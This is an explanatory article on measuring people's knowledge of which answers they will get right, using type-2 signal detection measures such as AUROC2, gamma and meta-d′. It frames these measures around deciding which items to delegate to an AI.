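# Measuring human metaknowledge with type-2 signal detection for delegation decisions

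## Why good delegation depends on knowing which answers you will get right

Metaknowledge is a person's knowledge of which questions they will answer correctly. Psychologists measure it by asking people how confident they are in each answer, then checking how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their main method, type-2 signal detection, grew out of a theory about how observers pick out faint signals from noise. It now bears on how to divide work between people and artificial intelligence (AI). Someone who can either answer a question or pass it to an AI has to guess which of the two is more likely to get it right, so they must estimate their own chance of being right as well as the AI's. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), effective delegation draws on self-monitoring and on judging one's own confidence.

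### One hundred items, two possible answerers

Suppose a person has 100 items to answer. They would get 70 right working alone, and an AI would get 77 right. The person looks at each item and, without seeing the AI's answer, either answers it or hands it to the AI.

These numbers are close to those of a real experiment from 2018. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues asked online workers to label 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each, and let them pass photographs to an image-recognition program. The workers knew the program's overall accuracy and earned five cents for every right answer, whether it was theirs or the program's. The program got 77 photographs right, while a separate group of workers who couldn't delegate averaged 71.7.

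If the person knows only the two averages, the best plan is to hand over everything and score 77. Picking items to keep at random makes things worse: keeping half of them gives 73.5 on average, and every random mixture lands somewhere between 70 and 77. To beat the AI, the person has to know something about individual items. Suppose the right answers of the two overlap like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
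|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 57 | 13 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

A person who knew exactly which 70 items they would get right would keep those and hand over the other 30, of which the AI would get 20, for a combined score of 90. A person who had it exactly backwards would hand over the 70 and keep the 30, for a combined score of 57. The person's average accuracy and the AI's are the same in both cases.

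The real experiment had about the same room for improvement. Fügener and colleagues counted a photograph as solved if either the unaided worker or the program had labelled it correctly, which gave a ceiling of 89.9%. Workers who had the button averaged 74.0%, below the program on its own. The ceiling depends on how much the person's correct answers overlap with the AI's, which the averages also don't determine. If the AI got right every item that the person gets right, perfect self-knowledge would yield 77%, no better than the AI alone. If the AI's errors, 23 in every 100 items, all fell on items the person can do, it would yield 100%.

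People who know which answers they will get right can delegate fairly well even without detailed knowledge of the AI. Fügener and colleagues propose that people do an item themselves if they are certain of the answer and otherwise delegate it. Keeping an item they are sure to get right never loses a point, and neither does delegating one they would get wrong, however bad the AI is. But the rule depends on their certainty being accurate, so a person who feels sure of wrong answers will do badly by following it.

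Delegation research borrowed the word "metaknowledge" for this ability. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, Russo and Schoemaker (1992) used it for "an understanding of the limits of our knowledge", and were concerned that managers are overconfident in general. Fügener and colleagues, who also cite later work by Lories and colleagues and by Evans and Foster, use it for the ability to assess one's own capabilities. Item-by-item delegation needs a narrower version of that ability, because a manager who learns to be 10% less sure of everything still doesn't know which items to hand over.

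### Signal detection from scratch

Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s as an account of how people make yes-or-no decisions from noisy evidence. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a radiologist searching a CT scan for a tumour.

The theory represents the radiologist's impression of how tumour-like a scan looks as a single number. This number varies even among healthy patients, because bodies differ and the radiologist's attention varies. The numbers for healthy scans therefore form a bell curve, and those for scans with tumours form a second bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some healthy scans look more suspicious than some scans with tumours.

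The radiologist needs a cut-off, called the criterion, to turn an impression into a decision. If the impression is above the criterion, the radiologist reports a tumour, and if it is below, the radiologist reports a clear scan. Reporting a tumour is a hit if the patient has one and a false alarm if not. Reporting a clear scan is a miss if the patient has a tumour and a correct rejection if not.

Moving the criterion changes all of these at once. A lower one catches more tumours and raises more false alarms, though the radiologist's eye is no better or worse than before. So the theory has a separate measure for the eye, d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. If both curves are normal and equally wide, the two rates are enough to calculate it:

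d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose the radiologist reads 100 scans, 50 of them with tumours, and reports a tumour in 35 of those 50 and in 15 of the healthy ones. The hit rate is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate 0.30, so d′ is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05. If the hospital then asks for fewer missed tumours and the radiologist lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation, the hit rate rises to about 0.85 and the false-alarm rate to about 0.49. Accuracy falls from 70% to 68%, but d′ is still about 1.05. The measure is useful because it separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes.

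### The same analysis, applied to one's own answers

The radiologist's diagnosis is a type-1 judgement, meaning an answer to the task itself. The radiologist can also make a type-2 judgement, which is a judgement about whether one's own answer is right. It usually takes the form of a confidence rating.

Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner drew this distinction in 1959, when they described two types of ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. Their type-2 analysis uses the same method but replaces "there is a tumour" with "my answer is right", and "yes" with "I am confident". Fleming and Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014) starts from the resulting two-by-two table, which counts high and low confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

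The two levels are easy to confuse because both use the same four names. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (Hohendorf and Bauer, 2023) sets the tables side by side, and the radiologist's figures show how they connect. The 70 right diagnoses consist of 35 hits and 35 correct rejections, and any of them becomes a type-2 hit if the radiologist is confident in it. The 30 wrong diagnoses consist of 15 misses and 15 false alarms, and confidence in any of them is a type-2 false alarm. A radiologist who confidently sends home a patient with a tumour has therefore made both a type-1 miss and a type-2 false alarm.

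For delegation, one only has to replace "confident" with "keeps the item" and "not confident" with "hands it over". The counts below are for an invented person with good but imperfect metaknowledge, on the 100 items from before:

| | Keeps the item | Hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| Would answer correctly (70) | 56 (type-2 hit) | 14 (type-2 miss) |
| Would answer wrongly (30) | 12 (type-2 false alarm) | 18 (type-2 correct rejection) |

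The type-2 hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that the person keeps, which is 56 out of 70, or 0.80. The type-2 false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the person keeps, which is 12 out of 30, or 0.40. Perfect metaknowledge would give H = 1 and F = 0. Someone who tossed a coin for each item, or treated every item alike, would have about equal H and F.

How many points the mistakes lose depends on the AI. A type-2 miss loses a point only if the AI then gets the item wrong, which can happen on at most 13 items in the example. A type-2 false alarm loses a point only if the AI would have got the item right, which is true of 20 items. The choice to delegate therefore affects the score only on these 33 discordant items, which either the person or the AI gets right, but not both. Keeping every item loses all 20 points and lowers the score from a possible 90 to 70, while handing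 over every item loses 13 and lowers it to 77.

The table only requires knowing whether each answer was right, so it works for a photograph with ten possible labels as well as a scan with two possible readings. But once a person hands an item over, nobody finds out whether they would have got it right, so half of the table stays empty. Fügener and colleagues worked around this by estimating each photograph's difficulty from the separate group who had to label all of them. How hard a photograph is for people in general is a decent substitute for the missing answers, but it reveals little about a particular worker who happens to know dog breeds.

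Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003 that the formula for d′ does not work for calculating a type-2 d′ from H and F. If the type-1 impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, the evidence behind right and wrong answers cannot also follow two such curves. Most wrong answers come from impressions that fell just on the wrong side of the criterion, so they cluster near it, while right answers spread much more widely. Researchers therefore turned to other summaries, including the area under the type-2 curve.

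Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence overall, regardless of accuracy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, as when answers given with "80% sure" turn out right 80% of the time. Usage varies, and Fleming and Lau list "calibration" as another name for bias. They also imagine a person who can easily tell their good answers from their bad ones but, out of modesty, rates every answer "low confidence." With a delegate button, this person would hand over all 100 items and score 77, making no use of what they know.

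### Confidence before and after answering

A person can state their confidence before attempting an item (prospective confidence) or after (retrospective confidence). Delegation depends on prospective confidence, since there is little point in handing over an item after doing the work. However, Nagamura and Onishi (2025) observe in *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* that most research on how accurately people judge themselves has concerned past answers, although planning and anticipating risks depend on predictions.

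People can be much better at judging an answer they have just given than at predicting whether they will get the next one right. In *Metacognition about the past and future* (2016), Fleming, Massoni and colleagues showed people two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and asked which held more. The 39 people in the analysis each did 200 rounds and rated their confidence after every one. Before every fifth round, they also predicted their chance of getting it right. On a scale where 0.5 means confidence is unrelated to which answers are right, the predictions were indistinguishable from 0.5, while the ratings scored clearly higher. Overconfidence was about the same in the predictions and the ratings, and people who were overconfident in one tended to be overconfident in the other. Each person made only 40 predictions, which is few for this kind of estimate, but a second measure led to the same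 conclusion.

Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, found much the same with 26 people who had to spot a higher-contrast striped patch among six. People whose prospective confidence was higher on average got more rounds right, but a given person's confidence did not reliably track the rounds on which they would do well. Someone deciding item by item whether to delegate needs that second kind of information.

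These results are less discouraging for delegation than they look, because in both experiments people made their predictions before seeing the item, and the researchers had adjusted the task so that each person would get about 71% right throughout. People had almost nothing to base a prediction on except their own state of mind. A worker deciding whether to delegate can see the photograph, and photographs vary widely in difficulty. In the labelling experiment, 41 of the 100 photographs were labelled correctly by fewer than 70% of unaided workers.

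The closest laboratory match is an anagram experiment in *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016). Volunteers worked on an anagram for 20 seconds, then saw a word for about a third of a second and decided whether it was the solution. In the group that rated their confidence after deciding, each step up the four-point scale multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.9. The figure was about 1.5 for a group that rated after seeing the word but before deciding, which is roughly a delegator's position, and about 1.3 for a group that rated before the word appeared. Confidence predicted accuracy in every group, but less strongly when rated before the decision. The drop from 1.9 to 1.5 is shaky, since it only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.046), and the difference between 1.5 and 1.3 could easily be chance.

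Siedlecka and colleagues also point out that people who have seen the word may silently decide on an answer before they rate their confidence. Delegators can do this too. Someone who half-solves every item before deciding whether to keep it will have confidence close to the retrospective kind, but will already have done most of the work that delegation might have saved.

How people are asked to judge their own memory may matter too. Nagamura and Onishi had 204 people remember short sequences of tones, then asked some to rate their memory and others to bet on it before the memory test. The task was otherwise identical, and the bets reflected what people remembered more accurately than the ratings did. Keeping an item instead of delegating it is a bet on one's own answer, so a plain confidence rating could understate how well a delegator knows which answers they will get right.

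Long tasks are probably the hardest case. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* argues that as AI systems take on longer chains of work, users get fewer chances to step in, and more depends on what they specify at the start and check at the end. A programmer deciding whether to hand over a day's work has read the request but not tried any of it, so the decision rests only on a prediction.

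## The type-2 ROC curve and its area

A person with the same insight as the invented delegator but more caution would have kept fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, so both H and F would have been lower. One pair of rates per person is therefore not enough to tell whether two people differ in insight or only in caution. To separate the two, researchers ask for a graded rating and calculate H and F at every cut-off the person could have used.

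### From ratings to a curve

Take another person who gets 70 of the 100 items right. They answer every item and rate their certainty from 1 ("guessing") to 4 ("sure"):

| Certainty | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right at this level | H, keeping this level and above | F, keeping this level and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 6 | 87% | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 67% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
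| 2 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 36% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns use each rating as a cut-off, which is how Fleming and Lau build the curve. If the person keeps only the answers they rated 4, they keep 40 of the 70 right answers (H = 0.57) and 6 of the 30 wrong ones (F = 0.20). If they also keep the 3s, they have 58 right and 15 wrong. Adding the 2s gives 66 right and 23 wrong, and adding the 1s means keeping everything, so both rates reach 1.

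Plotting F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis gives the points (0.20, 0.57), (0.50, 0.83), (0.77, 0.94) and (1, 1). Straight lines connect these points, starting from (0, 0), where the person keeps nothing. If the ratings were unrelated to being right, the points would fall along the diagonal, where H equals F. This person's curve bows above it.

The slope of each stretch of the curve depends on how accurate the person is at that rating. The first stretch, for the 4s, rises 0.57 while moving 0.20 to the right, a slope of about 2.86. The next three slopes are 0.86, 0.43 and 0.24. Multiplying a slope by the overall ratio of right to wrong answers, here 70 to 30, gives the odds of being right at that rating. For the 4s, that is 2.86 × 2.33, or 6.7, which equals the 40 right answers divided by the 6 wrong ones. A slope of 1 means the person is right 70% of the time at that rating,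 the same as their overall average. The 3s are slightly below that, at 67%.

If a person's type-2 ROC curve keeps getting flatter from left to right, the answers they gave higher confidence ratings were right more often. If answers rated 3 were right more often than answers rated 4, the curve would get steeper after the first point. The cut-off a delegator should use also depends on the AI's accuracy.

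### What the area means

The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, AUROC2. Adding the areas of the four strips beneath the straight lines gives 0.057 + 0.210 + 0.236 + 0.227 = 0.73.

*Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* interprets this area as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 1,286 of them, the wrong answer has it in 320, and the ratings tie in the other 494. Counting half the ties gives 1,533 out of 2,100, which is 0.73 again.

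An area of 1 means that every right answer got a higher rating than every wrong one, so some cut-off would let the person keep exactly the 70 items they can do. An area of 0.5 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, choosing the one with the higher rating is no better than chance at finding the right one. For this person, that method would find the right answer 73% of the time, which is well above chance but well short of perfect. The area is a different measure from their score on the task, although the two happen to be close here, at 73% and 70%.

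Areas below 0.5 are rare but possible. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, give the example of trick questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people are confident is Sydney. On a test full of such questions, people tend to be more confident when they are wrong, and a person's area might be 0.3.

### Gamma, phi and the confidence difference

Psychologists also use three simpler measures. Memory researchers have long preferred the first, the Goodman-Kruskal gamma, which uses the same pairs but leaves out ties. Gamma is the number of pairs in which the right answer had more confidence minus the number in which the wrong answer did, divided by the sum of those two numbers. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. In the example, it is (1,286 − 320) / (1,286 + 320), or 0.60.

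Much of gamma's popularity goes back to Nelson's (1984) *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*, which discussed eight measures then in use. A feeling of knowing is the sense that one would recognise an answer one can't recall. According to Higham and Higham, Nelson favoured gamma because it assumes only that ratings are ordered, can reach its maximum under most circumstances, and works with any number of rating levels.

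Ties are a serious weakness of gamma. Higham and Higham describe a hypothetical person who studies 50 word pairs, predicts their recall of each on a percentage scale, and later recalls 30. Gamma is 0.904 when the predictions are sorted into ten bins, 0.915 with five, and 0.932 with two. The person's memory and predictions don't change, but coarser bins create more ties, which gamma leaves out.

Masson and Rotello showed in simulations that gamma also changes when people become more or less willing to give high ratings, even if their insight stays the same. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, a study of memory judgements, lists three more criticisms. Gamma ignores how far apart two ratings are, it is unstable when researchers compute it separately on two halves of a test, and its scale isn't evenly spaced, which makes groups harder to compare.

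The phi correlation is the Pearson correlation between confidence and accuracy, with a right answer coded 1 and a wrong answer 0. It is 0.39 in the example. Phi treats the step from 1 to 2 on the confidence scale as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Its maximum also depends on how often the person is confident. Suppose someone gets 70 of 100 items right and feels confident about 46 answers, all of them right. Their phi is only 0.60, because 24 right answers got low confidence.

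The confidence difference is the simplest measure. The average rating is 3.34 for right answers and 2.47 for wrong ones, so the difference is 0.88 points. It doesn't account for how much the ratings vary within each group, and it depends heavily on how people use the scale. If the person collapsed their ratings into two levels and wrote 4 for the upper half and 1 for the lower half, the difference would be 0.99. If they wrote 3 and 2, it would be 0.33. The area, gamma and phi would be the same either way.

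### Is the area free of bias?

Fleming and Lau recommend the area over gamma and phi because, in theory, a general tendency to give high or low ratings doesn't affect it. Researchers still choose it for that reason, as in the 2026 memory study *The Memory Superiority Effect of Induced Insight in Semantic Versus Perceptual Levels*. The argument holds for the full curve, but a rating scale gives only a few points on it, and the person's caution in rating determines which ones.

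The example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the same person, with the same feelings about the same 100 answers, could only say "confident" or "not confident":

| Ratings | Area | Gamma | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four levels | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| "Confident" means 4 only | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| "Confident" means 3 or 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| "Confident" means 2, 3 or 4 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

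With two confidence levels, the curve has one corner, and the straight lines on either side of it cut off area that a finer scale would have included. The amount cut off depends on where the corner falls, so the area drops from 0.69 to 0.59 only because the person has become more willing to say "confident". Gamma rises when the scale gets coarser because it excludes the extra ties.

The same effect occurs with real ratings, though its direction varies between measures. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded people's ratings in three existing datasets to make them more or less confident overall. The area, phi and the confidence difference tended to rise with overall confidence, while gamma tended to fall. So "bias-free" fairly describes the theory behind the area but is too strong for an area computed from a handful of ratings.

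Supporters of gamma and supporters of the area disagree less than it seems. Higham and Higham proved that gamma is exactly twice the area minus one when no ratings tie. In the example, that formula gives 0.46 instead of 0.60, entirely because of ties. To test which estimate is more accurate, Higham and Higham simulated 36 experiments, each with 100,000 virtual participants whose true gamma they knew. The area-based estimate was closer to the true value in 31 of them. It was usually too low, while the traditional estimate was usually too high.

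If that pattern applies here, the person's true gamma is between 0.46 and 0.60, and a very fine scale would give an area between 0.73 and 0.80. The simulations assumed that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers each follow a bell curve, which Higham and Higham call plausible but not certain. In four of the five exceptions, people gave high ratings freely and the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones.

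Nelson had also objected that the area would be too erratic for memory experiments, which typically had only one or two dozen items per person. When Higham and Higham reran their simulations with 20 items each, both versions of gamma became noisier, but the area-based version was slightly less noisy on average. Higham and Higham suggest letting people rate confidence on a slider, since a finer scale brings both estimates closer to the truth. People given a scale from 0 to 100 often round to the nearest ten.

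### Lucky guesses

The area depends on how good the person is at the task, and a finer confidence scale doesn't fix this problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions with two possible answers. Ana knows 80 of the answers and Ben knows 20, and both guess the rest. Both know exactly which answers they know, and they mark those "sure" and everything else "guess".

Ana guesses 20 times and gets about 10 right, so about 10 of her 90 right answers are lucky guesses. Ben guesses 80 times and gets about 40 right, so about 40 of his 60 right answers are lucky guesses. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random from each person, Ana's right answer is one she knew eight times out of nine. Otherwise the two answers tie in confidence, which counts as half, so her area is 0.94. Ben's right answer is one he knew only a third of the time, so his area is 0.67. Both have perfect self-knowledge,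 but Ben's area is lower because more of his right answers are lucky guesses, which he can't tell from unlucky ones.

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) notes that even an ideal self-monitor can't predict which guesses will turn out right, so the area under the type-2 ROC curve must fall as the share of guesses rises. In Fleming and Lau's extreme case, a person performs entirely at chance. All their right answers are lucky guesses, so no confidence rating could distinguish them from the wrong ones, and the area is 0.5 however reflective the person is.

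The number of possible answers also affects the area, because it changes how often guesses succeed. If the questions had ten options, as in the photograph experiment, Ben would get only about 8 of his 80 guesses right. His area would then be 0.86, although he would know no more about himself than before.

Gamma avoids this problem only if every guess gets the same rating. It is then 1 for both Ana and Ben, because their lucky and unlucky guesses all tie and gamma drops ties. If they instead split their guesses at random between "guess" and "slight hunch", gamma becomes 0.94 for Ana and 0.50 for Ben. Rahnev found that gamma rose as tasks got easier, as did the area, phi and the confidence difference.

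The same reasoning applies when knowledge is a matter of degree, as it usually is. When scans are hard to read, the radiologist's two bell curves lie close together, and many correct diagnoses come from impressions that fell just on the right side of the criterion. Those diagnoses are partly luck, and the impressions behind them feel much like the ones that fell just on the wrong side. Galvin and colleagues proved that the area depends on both d′ and where the person places the type-1 criterion, so a radiologist who starts reporting more tumours can change their area without any change in self-knowledge.

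*Blind Insight* reports people who beat this limit. It looked at 33 people who did no better than chance at judging whether items were grammatical, yet whose confidence still carried some information about which judgements were right. In the study's analysis of where this came from, judgements made with some confidence were right about as often as chance, and those people called guesses were right less often than that. The overall difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Even if the effect is real, it would be of little use to a delegator, because the confident answers were still no better than chance.

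A mix of easy and hard items can also raise the area. Suppose 50 photographs are sharp and 50 are blurry, and a person gets 45 of the sharp ones and 25 of the blurry ones right. They say "confident" for every sharp photograph and "not confident" for every blurry one, but can't tell which of their answers within each group are right. Their area is 0.74, slightly higher than that of the person with four certainty levels. Spotting blurry photographs helps in deciding what to hand over, but anyone looking at the photographs could do it. Fleming and Lau therefore assume roughly constant difficulty when they discuss these measures.

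This makes it hard to compare people by their raw areas. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, describes two people who judge themselves equally well but differ in how well they do the task. A researcher who looked only at how well their confidence tracked their accuracy could wrongly conclude that one had more insight. In a laboratory, researchers can adjust the difficulty until both people get the same share right, as Fleming and colleagues did with their circles of dots. Without that control, they need a model of how accuracy limits confidence, such as the one behind meta-d′. A firm that measured Ana at 0.94 and Ben at 0.67 couldn't tell from those numbers whether Ben is a poor judge of his own answers or knows less about the subject.

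## Meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

To compare Ana and Ben fairly, a researcher needs to know how good each person's ratings could have been, given how well they do the task. *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) gives a way to work this out for tasks with two possible answers. Its measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce the person's ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's own d′ gives the M-ratio, also called metacognitive efficiency.

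### Reading the curve backwards

The ideal self-monitor bases confidence on all the evidence behind the answer and on nothing else. For an ideal radiologist with a d′ of 2 and no bias towards either diagnosis, impressions of healthy scans centre on −1, impressions of scans with tumours centre on +1, and the criterion is at 0. The further an impression lies from 0, the more likely the diagnosis is to be right, so the radiologist feels confident whenever the impression is more than a set distance from 0, say 1.

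Half of the tumour scans give an impression above 1, and 84% give one above 0 and so are diagnosed correctly, so H is 0.50 / 0.84, or 0.59. Among healthy scans, 2.3% give an impression above 1 and 15.9% give one above 0 and so are misdiagnosed, so F is 0.023 / 0.159, or 0.14. By symmetry, the "clear" diagnoses give the same H and F. Stricter and looser confidence cut-offs give other pairs of H and F, which together form one type-2 curve.

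For an ideal self-monitor, then, d′ and the type-1 criterion fix the whole curve. Galvin and colleagues had already described this dependence, and Maniscalco and Lau ran it in reverse. Given a person's ratings, they look for the d′ whose ideal curve matches them. The table shows five ideal radiologists, each of whom sets the cut-off so as to be confident about 59% of their right diagnoses:

| d′ of the ideal radiologist | Diagnoses that are right | Wrong diagnoses made with confidence (F) |
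|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 84% | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 69% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.48 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.59 |

Suppose a real radiologist reads 1,000 scans, half of them with tumours, and gets 841 right. Their d′ is 2. They are confident about 500 of the right diagnoses and 57 of the 159 wrong ones, so H is 0.59 and F is 0.36. An ideal radiologist with the same d′ would have been confident about only 23 wrong ones. Their ratings match the row for an ideal radiologist with a d′ of 1, so their meta-d′ is 1 and their M-ratio is 0.5.

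A colleague might have a d′ and a meta-d′ of 1. The colleague gets 69% of scans right, but the two radiologists' ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an area of about 0.66 for both. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, call this shared level "absolute" type-2 sensitivity and the comparison of meta-d′ with d′ "relative" type-2 sensitivity. The colleague has the better relative score, with an M-ratio of 1. An ideal radiologist with a d′ of 2 would reach an area of about 0.80, so the more accurate radiologist could improve their ratings without getting better at reading scans, but the colleague could not.

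Fleming and Lau read an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the answer and the confidence rating. That percentage depends on the units. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025), in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, define efficiency by comparing squared amounts of noise. In their simulations, this efficiency is close to the square of the M-ratio, so an M-ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an efficiency of about 0.49.

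The M-ratio is also unstable when d′ is small. Someone with a d′ of 0.1 and an estimated meta-d′ of 0.4 has an M-ratio of 4, though the two values differ by only 0.3. Some researchers therefore report the difference, meta-d′ − d′, instead. Others take the logarithm of the ratio, which also makes ratios of 0.5 and 2 equally far from the ideal ratio of 1.

### How the fit works

The hypothetical radiologist used only two confidence levels, so a single ideal curve fit the data exactly. With more levels, usually no ideal curve passes through every point, and a computer has to find the closest one. Maniscalco and Lau describe the procedure in their 2014 chapter.

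With a four-point confidence scale, the data are 16 counts, one for each combination of scan (tumour or healthy), diagnosis ("tumour" or "clear") and rating. The scans and diagnoses, without the ratings, give d′ and the criterion, c, which is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the two bell curves.

Maniscalco and Lau next set the ideal observer's criterion by holding constant the relative criterion, c′ = c/d′, rather than c itself. Suppose a cautious radiologist has a d′ of 3 and a c of 1, so c′ is 1/3. The centre of the tumour curve is at 1.5, and the cut-off is two-thirds of the way there from the midpoint. If meta-d′ turned out to be 1, the centre of the tumour curve would be at only 0.5. Holding c′ constant would put the cut-off at 0.33, again two-thirds of the way to the centre. Keeping c at 1 would put the cut-off beyond the centre, and the ideal observer would miss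 most tumours.

That leaves seven numbers to find: meta-d′ itself and six confidence criteria, three for each diagnosis. The confidence criteria divide each side of the cut-off into strips, one per rating. For any candidate set of values, the model predicts how often each rating should occur:

P(rating, given scan and diagnosis) = area of that scan's curve within the rating's strip / area of that curve on the diagnosis's side of the cut-off

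For example, with a d′ of 2 and a top strip starting at 1.5, a correct "tumour" diagnosis should get the top rating 37% of the time and an incorrect one 4% of the time. The likelihood of the data is the product of these probabilities, each raised to the power of the matching count. The computer adjusts the seven numbers to maximise the likelihood. Each probability is conditional on the scan and the diagnosis, so how often the person was right doesn't pull the estimate towards their actual d′.

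Maniscalco and Lau fitted meta-d′ to ten million simulated answers from an observer with a d′ of 2. The observer answered from one impression and rated confidence from a copy of it with added noise as large as the spread of the impressions. The fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07 and closely reproduced the simulated ratings.

That result may exaggerate the loss. In a conference poster, *New look at computing meta-d’ for confidence judgements*, Goertz, Koblinger and Fiser (2024) argue that the standard algorithm is exact only when meta-d′ equals d′. They calculate that at a d′ of 1.16, a true difference of 10% can come out as 30%. The simulation above has a similar gap. Someone who had also used the noisier copy to answer would have had a d′ of 2/√2, or 1.41, which is 29% below 2, while the fitted meta-d′ is 46% below. Among people with a similar d′, greater loss should still mean a lower M-ratio,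 so ranking them is safer than reading each ratio as a percentage.

Separate confidence criteria for the two diagnoses can affect delegation without changing meta-d′. In another example from the chapter, an observer with a d′ of 2 needs much stronger evidence to feel confident in one answer than in the other. F stays at 0.14, but H drops from 0.59 to 0.54. The meta-d′ model treats this drop as a result of how the person uses the confidence scale, so meta-d′ stays at 2. But a radiologist with these criteria who keeps only the scans they feel confident about would keep fewer of the ones they read correctly, despite an M-ratio of 1.

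### Repairs to the basic model

Some people judge their own accuracy better for one answer than for the other. A radiologist may be good at telling when a reported tumour is really there but poor at telling when a "clear" is wrong. Response-specific meta-d′ deals with this by fitting each diagnosis separately. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose ratings were noisier after one answer than after the other. The ordinary fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.17, roughly midway between the response-specific values of 0.77 and 1.56. A radiologist could use such values to decide what to delegate, perhaps keeping the scans that look like tumours and handing over the rest.

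A difference between the two answers can also arise without any difference in self-knowledge. If tumours vary more than healthy tissue does, the tumour curve is wider than the healthy one, and the two curves overlap less on the "tumour" side. Maniscalco and Lau simulated such an observer, with no added noise in the ratings and a healthy curve 0.7 times as wide as the tumour curve. The standard fit, which assumes equal widths, gave a d′ of 1.7 and separate meta-d′ values of 1.05 and 2.40. When they instead simulated unequal self-knowledge and fitted curves of unequal width, the fit was again close, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from ratings alone.

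The model can use unequal widths, but their ratio has to be estimated from data other than the ratings. A researcher could vary how often tumours occur, or the penalties for mistakes, and measure how the diagnoses shift. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, the web page that distributes the code, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal widths when such data aren't available. Researchers can also avoid the problem by showing a healthy scan and a tumour scan side by side and asking which has the tumour. Each trial then contains one of each, so neither answer should produce more variable impressions than the other.

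Sparse data are another problem, because good performers are rarely both sure and wrong, which leaves some of their response counts at zero. In *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, 45 of 65 participants had a zero in at least one of their 24 counts. The usual remedy, padding, adds a small amount to the counts, but it can bias the estimate when a person has given few ratings.

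Fleming's HMeta-d avoids padding by using hierarchical Bayesian estimation. A Bayesian fit starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in, so an empty cell is weak evidence that the outcome is rare. The fit is hierarchical because it estimates everyone in a group at once, along with the group's distribution of M-ratios. People with few or erratic ratings have less influence on the group estimate, and their own estimates move towards those of the others. Fleming checked that the starting range covered 167 earlier estimates from perception experiments. In simulations, the method outperformed the older ones when data were limited.

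HMeta-d mostly helps with comparing groups. A hospital could use it to test whether its junior doctors have lower metacognitive efficiency than its consultants. But the estimate for a single doctor partly reflects data from that doctor's colleagues.

### Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty

Meta-d′ measures how much information the confidence ratings carry, but not why they carry less than the answers do. As Fleming and Lau note, it can't distinguish a person whose evidence gets noisier before they rate it from one whose standard for "sure" changes from item to item, since both have a lower M-ratio. Process models are meant to go further by specifying how a person arrives at a confidence rating, with one parameter serving as the measure of self-monitoring.

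Meta-noise is the amount of extra noise that affects the confidence rating but not the answer. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* allows this noise to enter when a person reads their own evidence or when they turn their confidence into a rating. In both cases, more noise flattens the relation between evidence and confidence, until strong and weak evidence get similar ratings. The paper examines noise partly because earlier data and simulations had cast doubt on whether the M-ratio is independent of task performance.

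Meta-uncertainty comes from a model called CASANDRE, short for "confidence as a noisy decision reliability estimate". *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* gives its central equation:

confidence = (distance of the impression from the criterion) / (the person's estimate of their own noise)

An impression that lies 1 unit from the criterion gives a confidence of 2 if the radiologist thinks their impressions vary by 0.5, and a confidence of 0.5 if they think the variation is 2. The radiologist's estimate of this variation changes from one decision to the next, and meta-uncertainty measures how much. A person with high meta-uncertainty can read the evidence well and still misjudge how far to trust it. The model also fits choices with no right answer, such as choosing between a lottery and a certain payment.

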